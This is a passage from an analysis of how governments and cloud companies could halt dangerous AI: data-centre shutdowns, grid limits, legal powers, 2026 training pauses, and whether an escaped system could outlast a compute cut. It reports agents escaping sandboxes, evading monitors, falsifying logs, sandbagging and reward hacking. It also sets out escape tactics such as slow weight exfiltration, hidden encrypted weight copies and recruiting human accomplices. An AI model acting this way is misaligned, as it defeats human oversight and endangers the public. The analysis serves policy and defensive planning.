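Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) cover emergencies of this kind in an appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, MIRI's inventory of what a halt would need. The first task they describe is finding the hardware, for instance by tracing the system's internet address or recognising text it has written. If the system has spread to only a few data centres, they think investigators might locate them easily. If many copies are running on home computers or a network of hacked machines, finding them could be "effectively impossible".

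They would also try to slow the spread with identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance-work platforms. Other measures include testing important software for weaknesses beforehand and urging the public not to cooperate with rogue systems. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains would need safeguards to keep one failure from setting off others. Most of these measures have to be in place before the emergency. Identity checks would have missed the agent in the Brown example because it was using a real customer's account.

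### What a cloud company can do from a distance

Customers of a cloud company usually rent virtual machines, which are software versions of computers that share physical servers. The company's management software can stop any of these virtual machines. Most servers also contain a separate controller that can turn the server off even when its main processor has stopped responding. Engineers can use these tools from another city or country. Staff in the building can also open the circuit breakers, and some data centres have an emergency control that cuts mains and battery power together.

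Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of such measures. They give their highest rating, meaning no technological hurdles, to regular inspections, the tracking of chip shipments, and data-centre controls such as switches that turn off chips and limits on the links between them. Location tracking and usage limits built into the chips get the lowest rating, for measures that lack even working prototypes, as does monitoring through software. They consider shutting down a dangerous system "relatively technically straightforward" if it is confined to data centres.

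These 2025 ratings cover technology, not law. They are compatible with the Brown team's pessimism, because a government can struggle to compel a measure that an operator could easily carry out.

A willing operator can also use its own equipment to disconnect the building from outside networks. This is usually the best first step because it stops the system from reaching its victims or sending out more copies, and it preserves the contents of the servers' memory, which investigators would lose in a power cut.

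Without the operator's help, the government would have to approach every carrier that serves the building, as well as the internet exchanges where networks meet. If a site had eight connections and officials had a 95 per cent chance of cutting each one, they would have a 66 per cent chance of cutting all eight. An unlisted satellite terminal could keep the system connected.

### Why cutting the grid leaves the chips running

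Large data centres are designed to survive a power cut. Batteries immediately supply power for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power, and Northern Virginia, the centre of the American industry, has had several such events.

The largest came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a high-voltage line out of service. According to PJM, the country's biggest grid operator, data centres across the area reacted to the disturbance by disconnecting from the grid and switching to their own generators. The loss of the first 2,970 megawatts or so of demand pushed up the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation by a PJM engineer, puts the whole transfer at about 3,800 megawatts,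 the largest PJM has experienced. That was nearly 4 per cent of the demand on its system.

Nobody ordered the data centres to switch. According to Power Magazine, each building's equipment did what its owner had set it to do. A government that cut the supply to these buildings would set off the same response. The utility could not tell from its meter whether a building had shut down, because a data centre running on generators draws as little from the grid as one that has stopped.

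Backup generators can also keep data centres running for much longer than an emergency shutdown could wait. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* reports, citing Virginia's environmental agency, that data centres in Loudoun County ran on backup power for several days in summer 2025 after a fire disabled the substation that served them.

A site running on diesel generators would eventually depend on fuel deliveries, which police could stop on the road. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre for each kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site would use about 25,000 litres an hour. Two days' supply would be 1.2 million litres. Once that ran out, the site would need a 35,000-litre tanker about every 85 minutes. Luke and Harrison (2026), geographers who study electricity supply, consider on-site diesel an emergency measure and not a long-term solution, which is some reassurance if a halt has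 to last for months.

New sites may not need the grid at all. *White House wins pledge from tech firms* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the research firm Cleanview found 46 planned American data centres that would supply their own electricity. Their combined capacity is about 56 gigawatts, roughly 30 per cent of all planned capacity. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. Federal policy encourages the trend, and in March 2026 seven technology companies signed a White House pledge to build, bring or buy the power their data centres need, so that households would not have to pay for it. To switch off a gas-powered site, a government would have to close a pipeline valve instead of cutting a grid connection. That might work better, because a site can store much less gas than diesel, but it would involve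 another company and another set of laws.

### Who may order a disconnection

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including backup power, the difficulty of finding the right building, and legal and institutional uncertainties.

PJM admitted that it currently has no authority to curtail power to data centres, according to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot. In August 2026 it proposed an emergency procedure for electricity shortages, under which utilities would reduce or transfer data centres' demand before cutting off households. The procedure would also be of little use against a dangerous AI system, because data centres would switch to their backup generators and the chips would keep running.

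Other powers over data centres have the same limitation. Texas has told its regulators to write standards for disconnecting large users in grid emergencies, Particle News reports. AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities reserve the right to shut off a data centre's energy in a citywide emergency. Both measures are meant to protect the electricity supply, so a court might not let officials use them against a dangerous AI when that supply was not at risk.

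Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the federal government emergency powers over electricity. In May 2025 the Department of Energy used them to keep open a Michigan coal plant that was about to close. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, calls that order unprecedented in several ways and describes litigation over who should pay for it. Using the same section to cut off a customer's power would probably lead to another lawsuit.

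Reliability rules offer no quicker way to cut power to data centres. The organisation that writes mandatory standards for the North American grid does not yet have any for data centres. After an order from federal regulators on 16 July, it has until 31 December 2026 to submit the first set. PJM expects standards in 2027 that would require data centres to stay connected through minor faults, rather than give anyone the power to disconnect them.

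Colgan and colleagues therefore think that if companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court, with cutting power through the grid as a weak fallback. American judges can issue urgent orders within a day or so, but only if someone brings a legal claim with enough evidence to persuade them. In the Brown example, much of the evidence would be in logs that the agent had falsified.

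### One site under three operators

A cloud site that draws 100 megawatts could hold about 70,000 H100 chips. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre's total draw is roughly twice that of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset on who holds the world's AI hardware. Suppose an escaped system is running on some of those chips and the operator wants to help.

The developer calls the cloud company, which spends half an hour verifying the call. Engineers then block the site's outside connections, save what evidence they can, stop the virtual machines and turn off the servers remotely. The site's power demand falls from 100 megawatts to almost nothing, and a technician confirms that the generators are not running. This might take two hours. If the engineers know which machines the system is using, they could stop only those without affecting other customers.

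Suppose the operator refuses, perhaps because it thinks the alarm is false and fears lawsuits from its customers. The government takes a day to get a court order, which the operator ignores, and another day to persuade the utility to disconnect the site. The generators start within seconds and have fuel for 48 hours, so the chips stop four days after the refusal, as long as the police turn back every fuel tanker. The government could enforce the court order much faster by sending officers into the building with electricians who know how to shut off the mains, batteries and generators. That could stop the chips a few hours after the judge signs.

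In the last case the operator is willing, but the system has taken over the management software. The engineers send the shutdown commands, and their screens show the servers as off while the chips keep running. A technician who read the site's power meter would see that the site was still drawing close to 100 megawatts. Staff could then open the breakers by hand and finish the shutdown in perhaps six hours. If nobody checked the meter, they might believe for days that the servers were off.

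Willing staff with independent instruments can therefore deal with a compromised system faster than a government can deal with an unwilling company. But the example covers one site, and sending electricians to every large American data centre would be a much bigger task. Harvard researchers studied 403 of the largest in 2024 and 2025, and their lead author says the country now has more than twice as many, according to CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity as some*.

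### How much compute five companies could stop

The companies that own the chips are much easier to reach. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All five are American and can manage their data centres remotely, so the US government could have many chips in other countries shut down through these five companies, without asking foreign utilities to disconnect them. The chips could be off before any host country objected.

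Epoch AI's best guess is that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at that time, out of 20 million sold. If the five companies' share of the running chips was also 71 per cent, they could have stopped about 11.4 million, leaving 4.6 million on. Stopping only the leading specialist AI developers would achieve far less, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had access to fewer than four million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so a halt would have to include the companies they rent from.

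Epoch AI's figures are uncertain because they rely on company disclosures and analysts' estimates. They also leave out chips smuggled into China and some owners, so the five companies' true share may be lower than 71 per cent. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the company that rents them out, which is useful for planning a halt, but investors or data-centre builders jointly own some of that hardware. Microsoft also rents chips from smaller cloud companies and provides them to its own customers. It could presumably cut off those customers, but the smaller companies might still be able to run the chips.

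Assuming full cooperation is also optimistic. If each company has the 90 per cent chance of compliance assumed earlier, the five would on average stop 64 per cent of the world's compute. Governments could raise the chance of compliance by agreeing beforehand on contacts, the wording of an order and the method of proof. Vermeer studied possible responses to a rogue AI and concluded that short-notice action by one party would probably not be enough.

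The companies would have to coordinate their shutdowns with grid operators. Stopping 11.4 million H100-equivalents would remove about 16 gigawatts of demand at 1.4 kilowatts each, a figure that overstates the needs of newer, more efficient chips. That is four times the Virginia event, although it would be spread over many grids. PJM needed nine minutes to get the July imbalance back within its limits. Reducing the load in stages over an hour or two would be safer than switching everything off at once and would add little to the time a halt takes.

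A cut of 71 per cent falls short of the 90 to 99 per cent that Buterin proposed. Governments would also have to stop about two-thirds of the chips that the five companies don't own to reach 90 per cent, and 97 per cent of them to reach 99 per cent. Those chips belong to smaller cloud companies, AI developers with their own data centres, many other businesses, and companies in China, which an American order would not cover.

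## Stopping training runs or stopping deployed models

A government that could reach the five big cloud companies would still have to tell them whether to stop training, inference or both. Stopping training would prevent the next model but leave every existing one running. If the order covered inference, the existing models would stop, and everyone who relies on them would lose access.

### What each halt leaves running

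Stopping a training run is less disruptive than stopping a deployed model. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, so a halt loses little work. They can also return to an earlier checkpoint if the model has learned unwanted behaviour, but this does not undo what a deployed model has done on other people's computers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task properly. It resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour.

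Existing models would keep working through a training halt, and agents could still write code, run small experiments and find better training methods for later use. METR has found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). If better methods cut the computation needed for a given model to a third each year, a developer could build that model with a ninth of the computation after a two-year halt. Barnett and colleagues would therefore ban the relevant research as well as limit training.

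An inference halt would stop the research agents too, but it would also cut off hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots, hospitals that use AI to write up consultations, and companies that have built it into their daily work. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that the loss of one model could disrupt such work overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to be at greater risk because many of them depend on the same few models. Both men work for companies that sell security products, but the June order against Fable 5 supports their basic point. Fable 5's users could switch to another model, which would be impossible if all inference were halted.

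### Why the line has blurred

The distinction between training a model and running it was clearer when training mostly meant pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset. Developers now follow pretraining with extensive reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt is inference, so a large RL run contains many running agents, often with tools and the ability to execute code. Any of them can misbehave long before the model is finished.

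This happened in September 2026, when an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July and the Anthropic models that broke into three organisations were being tested, not trained or used by customers, so an order that named only training runs and released products would have missed them.

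Developers also use new models internally before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats unauthorised actions by a model as a danger during internal development as well as after release. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Such a model could do harm while only its developer's staff were using it. OpenAI has paused internal access to an unreleased model.

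Barnett and colleagues separate three powers that an authority might need: restricting training, restricting inference, and restricting post-training, which improves a model after pretraining. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of post-training that resembles both training and inference. A halt order would have to name RL, testing, and internal use, or company lawyers would decide whether it covered them.

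### What the companies paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work in 2026. These pauses are the best evidence so far of what a selective halt covers in practice.

| Developer and date | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until staff had cleared each workload |
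| OpenAI, announced 18 August | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and RL in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, longer for some environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
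| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI first responded to the July attack by halting inference inside its own research clusters. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company restored a limited, more secure way to run code "fairly quickly" and then went through the remaining workloads one at a time. OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August OpenAI also paused some work on Astra, and it voluntarily told the US administration that it would delay the release, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

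The September pause was broader, and outsiders had trouble following it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after a disclosure on 25 September. But according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says it resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September, the day of the chatbot incident. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October. A rival government relying on public statements would have learned of the pause five days late and of its end 22 days late.

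OpenAI also decided for itself when the pause could end. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they escaped their sandboxes (isolated computing environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and then reported that it knew of no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a modest standard for a pause prompted by an escape. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. They had not verified OpenAI's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

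Anthropic's statements show that a "pause" can cover all of a model's training or only part of it. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would need no pause if the safeguards in its risk report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused higher-risk RL on unreleased models for several weeks and that some environments were still waiting for review. Both statements can be true because the models kept training in other environments. In April it had also frozen changes to its RL environments for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could get by cheating.

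The delay to Anthropic's next model is different because no incident forced it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, says it will last from November to January so that Anthropic can improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) confirms that pretraining will not start before January. Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help build its successor, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. This wait halts inference for one use of the model, and it is the only one of these measures designed to slow research by AI agents.

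These cases show that a willing developer can pause part of its work while apparently keeping normal service for customers, and can do so again a few weeks later. OpenAI says its security overhaul brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it expects to pause again. The cases provide little evidence about longer or imposed pauses. The completed pauses lasted days or weeks, whereas Buterin wants one or two years, and in each case the company could choose the terms.

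### Telling the two workloads apart

A government that wanted to stop training but spare deployed models would need a way to tell whether a data centre was training a model or running one. The traffic between the chips is the most useful clue. Suppose a model's weights fill a terabyte and a developer trains it on 10,000 chips, in groups of 100 that each hold a copy of the model. After every training step, the groups have to combine their updates, so each group sends about two terabytes to the others. If a step takes ten seconds, each group sends 200 gigabytes a second continuously for weeks.

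If the same 100 chips instead serve customers and produce 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, the text comes to about 40 kilobytes a second, five million times less. The chips within the group may still exchange a lot of data with each other, but they don't need to exchange any with other groups. An inspector could see the difference from network equipment without reading anybody's prompts. Power use would be a second clue, since thousands of chips in a training run tend to speed up and slow down together, whereas customer demand rises and falls with the time of day.

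The same difference makes a partial halt possible. If inspectors limited each group's outside connection to ten gigabits a second, every training step would need about 27 minutes of communication, and a run of 100,000 steps would take five years, while customers would notice nothing. But a developer could have the groups combine their results only once every hundred steps, which would cut the total communication time to about 19 days. A cap on connections would therefore slow a determined developer but not stop it.

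RL is harder to catch because most of it is inference. Groups of chips can attempt tasks separately and need only an occasional copy of the updated weights, which takes 13 minutes to arrive over the same ten-gigabit connection. An inspector would have to check whether the weights were changing. The operator could register a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved weights file and keep a log of requests and replies, and the inspector would rerun a random sample of the requests on trusted chips. If the replies differed by more than the usual small variations between chips, somebody had probably changed the model. Because the operator could leave secret work out of the log, the inspector would also have to account for every chip's time.

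Barnett and colleagues list classifying workloads from outside measurements as a data-centre control that faces no technological hurdles, but they give no error rate. They think significant further work would be needed on chips that can run models but cannot train them efficiently, which are the basis of Fithian and Holliday's planned stop. Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, is more sceptical. He argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor, because data, algorithms and computing power are spread across the world economy. His argument is stronger for inference, which can run on small groups of chips almost anywhere, than for training a leading model, which still needs a very large and visible cluster.

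Buterin's cut of 90 to 99 per cent in compute does not require anyone to distinguish training from inference on the day of the order. A security module can check for a signature, and a technician can open a circuit breaker, without identifying the chip's workload. Nobody has to decide whether RL counts as training, and a developer cannot pass off one workload as the other. This saves time in an emergency, but it stops harmless work as well as dangerous work.

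If the halt goes on, the chips left running could be used for a new training run. Epoch AI estimated that 16 million H100-equivalents were running, so a 99 per cent cut would leave about 160,000 on. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 160,000 linked chips could do the 10^25 calculations of a large training run in about 17 hours. To prevent this, whoever allowed those chips to stay on would have to keep them scattered or make sure they only ran existing models.

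### Models that nobody can recall

Any halt that relies on a developer works only if the developer still controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights for anyone to download, so closing accounts or shutting down the developer's servers has no effect on the downloaded copies. A misaligned open-weight model would not need to escape, because people would copy it and run it themselves.

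Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and the size of the gap determines how long a developer's ability to shut down its own model remains useful. StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models. If both remain true, an ability that first appears in a closed American model could appear in a downloadable one within about a year.

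A training halt would work much better if Chinese developers joined it. If only American companies stopped for a year, open-weight models, which anyone can download, could catch up with those companies' models. If everyone stopped, open-weight models would stay roughly where they were, apart from fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a small amount of extra training. Fine-tuning on a few chips can be enough to remove a model's safeguards, and no inspector would notice. Barnett and colleagues looked at two possible remedies, models that resist fine-tuning and models that run only on particular hardware, and found that neither has a working prototype.

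Restricting the release of dangerous models has no such technical obstacle. A halt order should forbid the publication of frontier weights from its first hour, since the ban would be a small burden and nobody can reverse a publication. Only halting the hardware itself would help with weights that are already public. That would stop the copies on industrial chips, but small models would still run on home computers. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt those machines, unless capable enough models have already spread. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is already on phones, laptops and company networks, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

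### Four threats compared

In this table, a training halt covers pretraining and RL. An inference halt covers every model that a developer or its cloud partners run, including for the developer's internal use. The compute cut is the one Buterin proposed.

| Threat | Training halt | Inference halt | 90–99% compute cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous training run in progress | Stops it, but the last checkpoint survives | Stops RL, not pretraining | Stops it, unless it uses chips left running |
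| A deployed model misbehaving | No effect on the model | Stops it | Stops most copies, along with most other AI |
| Internal agents doing AI research | Leaves the agents working and delays the use of their results | Stops them | Stops most of them, and most experiments |
| Copies already outside | No effect on the copies | No effect on machines that others control | Stops most copies on industrial chips, but their weights survive |

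A training halt would be a reasonable response to a worrying test result, which concerns what the next model might do, but it would do little against an agent that is already attacking somebody. An inference halt handles the first three threats quite well if it also covers RL and testing. It fails against the fourth, copies running on machines the developer doesn't control. Of the three measures, only a compute cut affects those copies.

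An inference halt could also shut down the systems that watch for misbehaviour, because these are often AI models themselves. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference it monitors. An order that stopped inference but allowed pretraining to continue, or let a few agents run for essential services, would have to exempt the monitors. Otherwise the remaining work would go unmonitored.

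### Stopping in stages

Because the halts differ so much in cost, governments could order them one after another. A graduated halt might have four steps:

- stop the run, test or agent that raised the alarm;
- stop frontier training, testing and internal use of the most capable models at every developer;
- withdraw those models from customers and leave older ones running;
- cut 90 to 99 per cent of industrial-scale compute.

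The rule for doubtful alarms explains the appeal of the second step. In the earlier example, with an 8 per cent chance that the alarm was real, the full pause was worth ordering only for a loss of more than about 14 times its cost. Suppose the second step cost 2 per cent as much and still prevented 30 per cent of the loss. On those invented figures, it would be worth ordering for any loss greater than about 0.83 times the cost of the full pause.

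Developers are also far more willing to accept the lower steps. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Amodei, in the essay announcing the delay, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that the company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He has a commercial interest in that position, since Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market less than two weeks earlier. But a plan that begins with measures the companies have already taken voluntarily will meet less resistance than one that begins by switching off all their systems.

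The objection to graduated steps is that they take time. If officials waited two days after each step to see whether it had worked, the compute cut would come six days after the first order, in addition to the time spent noticing the problem and deciding to act. That delay would be too long in the example of a system that needs ten days to become uncontainable. A capable system might also behave well after the first step, so that nobody ordered the second. It could even infer from the early steps that people had become suspicious while it still had time to copy itself.

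OpenAI's experience over the summer supports the objection. After agents took over an internal server in early July, staff repaired it and restarted the tests within days, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. This graduated response failed because people resumed the tests before they understood what had happened. But nobody would have cut the world's computing power over one compromised server. Keeping those tests stopped until somebody could explain the agents' behaviour would have prevented the attack with very little disruption.

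Two changes would remove much of the delay. First, officials should choose the starting step by the kind of threat instead of always starting with the lowest. If there is good evidence that the weights have left the developer's network, they should start with the compute cut, because the first three steps don't affect copies outside the network. Second, where the system still seems confined, the next step could start automatically unless someone independent of the developer certified within a day that the current one had worked. The full cut would then come after three days instead of six. This would extend the principle behind OpenAI's 30-minute rule to governments, but it would also cause more unnecessary halts. The last automatic step would do the most damage if the certifier were merely slow, so governments might reasonably keep a human decision there.

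## Whether an escaped system could outlast a halt

If the weights have left the developer's network, only a compute cut affects the copies. To keep running without its developer, a system needs the weights, enough chips to run them, money or stolen access to get those chips, and persistence, which means staying on a machine after somebody restarts it, repairs it or closes the account. Whether a halt would permanently stop the copies depends on these four things, and it takes away chips but does much less to the other three.

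### What a system needs to survive

Sending a terabyte of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 2.2 hours. In the fast case worked out earlier, the chips stopped about 32 hours after the first sign, which is long enough to send the file 14 times. If each place that received the file also sent it on, the number of copies could in theory double every 2.2 hours.

A transfer that fast would be easy to notice. At the rates assumed earlier, a site with 10,000 chips that serves only text sends its customers about four megabytes a second, and a leak at one gigabit a second would add 125. A system could instead send the file at ten megabits a second, which would add less than a third to normal traffic and take about nine days. Developers could make this harder by capping how much data can leave the site each day. Even an imperfect cap would help, because an incomplete weights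 file is useless. A cap would do nothing about open-weight models, whose files are already public.

Chips are harder to get. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 are just enough to hold a terabyte, and a copy needs more to do useful work. The calculations below assume a generous 72 chips per copy. The chips also need fast links to each other, so a thousand hacked office computers would be a poor substitute. Still, as Colgan and colleagues point out, many more sites could run a system than could have trained it.

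Running across several data centres protects an AI system from being shut down only when the machines belong to people who can't or won't stop it. Anthropic was able to take Fable 5 offline everywhere in under five hours in June because it still controlled every copy. Vox notes that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres and infers that killing a rogue AI might require killing large parts of the internet, but that doesn't follow from the number of data centres.

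If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a copy of the system running on 72 chips would cost $144 an hour, or about $1.3 million a year. At 100 tokens a second per chip, the copy could run 144 agents that each write 50 tokens a second, so each agent would have to earn only $1 an hour. A system capable of skilled work could probably earn that, but to get paid it would need a bank account, an identity and customers who don't check whom they are paying. Otherwise it would have to steal the chips or the money.

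An escaped system would lose hosts as owners wipe servers, patch flaws and question unexpected bills. If each copy has a 10 per cent chance of losing its host in any week, a lone copy has about a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting a year. A group of copies survives only if it finds new hosts at least as fast as it loses old ones.

### How close today's models are

METR introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023 for a model doing all this for itself. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes how rogue agents could copy themselves and cause harm. It judged that authorities probably could not shut down stealthy clusters of such agents, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary. METR nevertheless gave low priority to a specific test threshold for this threat and preferred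 to measure general autonomy and the ability to adapt. A compute licence would stop even such hidden clusters if their chips carried the lock.

The best measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations of the skills self-replication would take, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 over time. The best model succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time in early 2023, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

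Models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep access to them. AISI concluded that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. The tests are simplified, run in a sealed environment and use simulated versions of some outside services. AISI had also seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

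The sceptics' case rests largely on those caveats, and it is reasonable. Suppose a system has a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four stages: obtaining its weights, obtaining chips, installing itself and staying there. It would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. It could try again after a failure, but failures leave traces. If one failed attempt in five exposed the system and stopped it for good, it would eventually succeed about 43 per cent of the time. If half of the failures did, it would succeed about 23 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative, because AISI's 60 per cent is an average over tasks and nobody knows how often a failed attempt would expose a system. They do suggest that a defender gains a good deal by noticing failures, even without making any stage harder.

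AISI designed RepliBench to help rule out replication. A model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate, but passing them all would not prove that it could, because the benchmark never tests the whole sequence. Rising scores therefore weaken the evidence that models can't replicate without showing that they can. Anyone reassured by a 5 per cent score in 2023 now needs a different reason not to worry.

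A model might also deliberately do badly on tests. AISI found that some models can do this when told to, and that its methods for detecting it work less well on harder tasks. It found no model reasoning about underperforming on purpose in more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests, though in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and behaved differently.

The July 2026 attack provides evidence that a sealed test cannot, because OpenAI's agents really did gain access by theft. But their model ran on OpenAI's chips throughout, so they never had to pay for computing or find somewhere to host a terabyte of weights, and halting the tests halted the agents. There is therefore much less evidence for the later stages, which AISI found hardest, than for the earlier ones.

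An escaped system could also persuade or pay a person to rent servers and install its weights, which would remove most of the obstacles that the sceptics rely on. It would need only one such accomplice. Neither AISI's figures nor the July attack measures the ability to recruit one.

### What would be left after the cut

It is safer to start from the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted as sold by the end of 2025 than from the smaller number running, because someone could plug in a chip stored in a warehouse. At 72 chips a copy, the cuts discussed so far would leave enough chips for the following numbers of copies.

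| Cut | H100-equivalents left | Copies, if the system had every remaining chip | Copies, if it had 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 278,000 | 2,800 |
| 71% (five American companies) | 5.8 million | 81,000 | 810 |
| 90% | 2 million | 28,000 | 280 |
| 99% | 200,000 | 2,800 | 28 |

All of these figures have probably grown. If the stock grew 2.3-fold during 2026, which is the rate Petrie cites for Nvidia's chips, a 99 per cent cut would now leave 460,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 6,400 copies. But no escaped system would get every remaining chip, so the last column is closer to a plausible bad case.

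Even 28 copies would be more than enough to run as many agents as took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which was about 700. At 144 agents a copy, five copies could run that many on 360 chips, fewer than one in 500 of those left after a 99 per cent cut. The cut would not stop an attack of that size if the system already held a few of the racks left running.

The halt would do much more to prevent growth. Before it, a system with money could rent more chips at any time. Afterwards, nearly all rentable chips would be off, and the rest would be scarce, expensive and closely watched. Without new hosts, the copies would dwindle. If 28 copies each had that 10 per cent weekly chance of losing their host, on average fewer than two would still be running after six months, and the chance that any were running after a year would be about one in nine.

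A halt would slow retraining most. Consider a training run of 10^27 calculations, 100 times the size of the earlier 10^25 example. If the system held 1 per cent of the world's chips, or 200,000, the run would take 58 days with the chips perfectly linked and running at full speed. After a 99 per cent cut, the system would have 2,000 chips and the same run would take almost 16 years. The system could still adjust itself by fine-tuning, but it could hardly build a much stronger successor.

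The cut would also slow the system down by pushing it onto worse hardware. A halt aimed at AI chips would leave ordinary servers running, and one with enough memory could run the model without AI chips, though perhaps at only five tokens a second. A job that needed a million tokens would then take more than two days instead of under six hours. The system would be badly hampered, but it could still send emails, move money or wait.

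The weights file would survive a halt on disk. Suppose that the system had left 50 copies on disks around the world and that investigators had an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each one. They would have less than an 8 per cent chance of finding all 50. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding them all, they would need about a 99.8 per cent chance of finding each copy. Cloud companies could search their storage for the file's cryptographic fingerprint, but changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and encryption hides the contents. No model would need to be running to restart the system from a surviving file, because a short script on a cheap server could check every day whether chips were available to rent again.

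A halt limits an escaped system's growth, speed and retraining. It does not remove the system, but it makes removal easier. Inspectors who checked 100 groups of 72 chips a day would need more than seven years to check 20 million running chips. If only 200,000 were running, they would need four weeks, and any other building that drew power and gave off heat like an AI data centre would be suspect. Companies could use the halt to patch the flaws the system had exploited, cancel its credentials and close its accounts. Whether the chips could safely be turned back on would depend on how much of this work was done.

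### RAND's last resorts

Some people think governments could fall back on more drastic measures if a halt failed. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three such measures for RAND. He assumed that the system had spread around the world, or was about to, and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He considered only measures with global reach that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice, which excluded local steps such as cutting power to data centres.

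The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, in which nuclear warheads detonated in space would induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. At full strength, about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But each detonation produces more than three-quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States at that level would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would need to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover.

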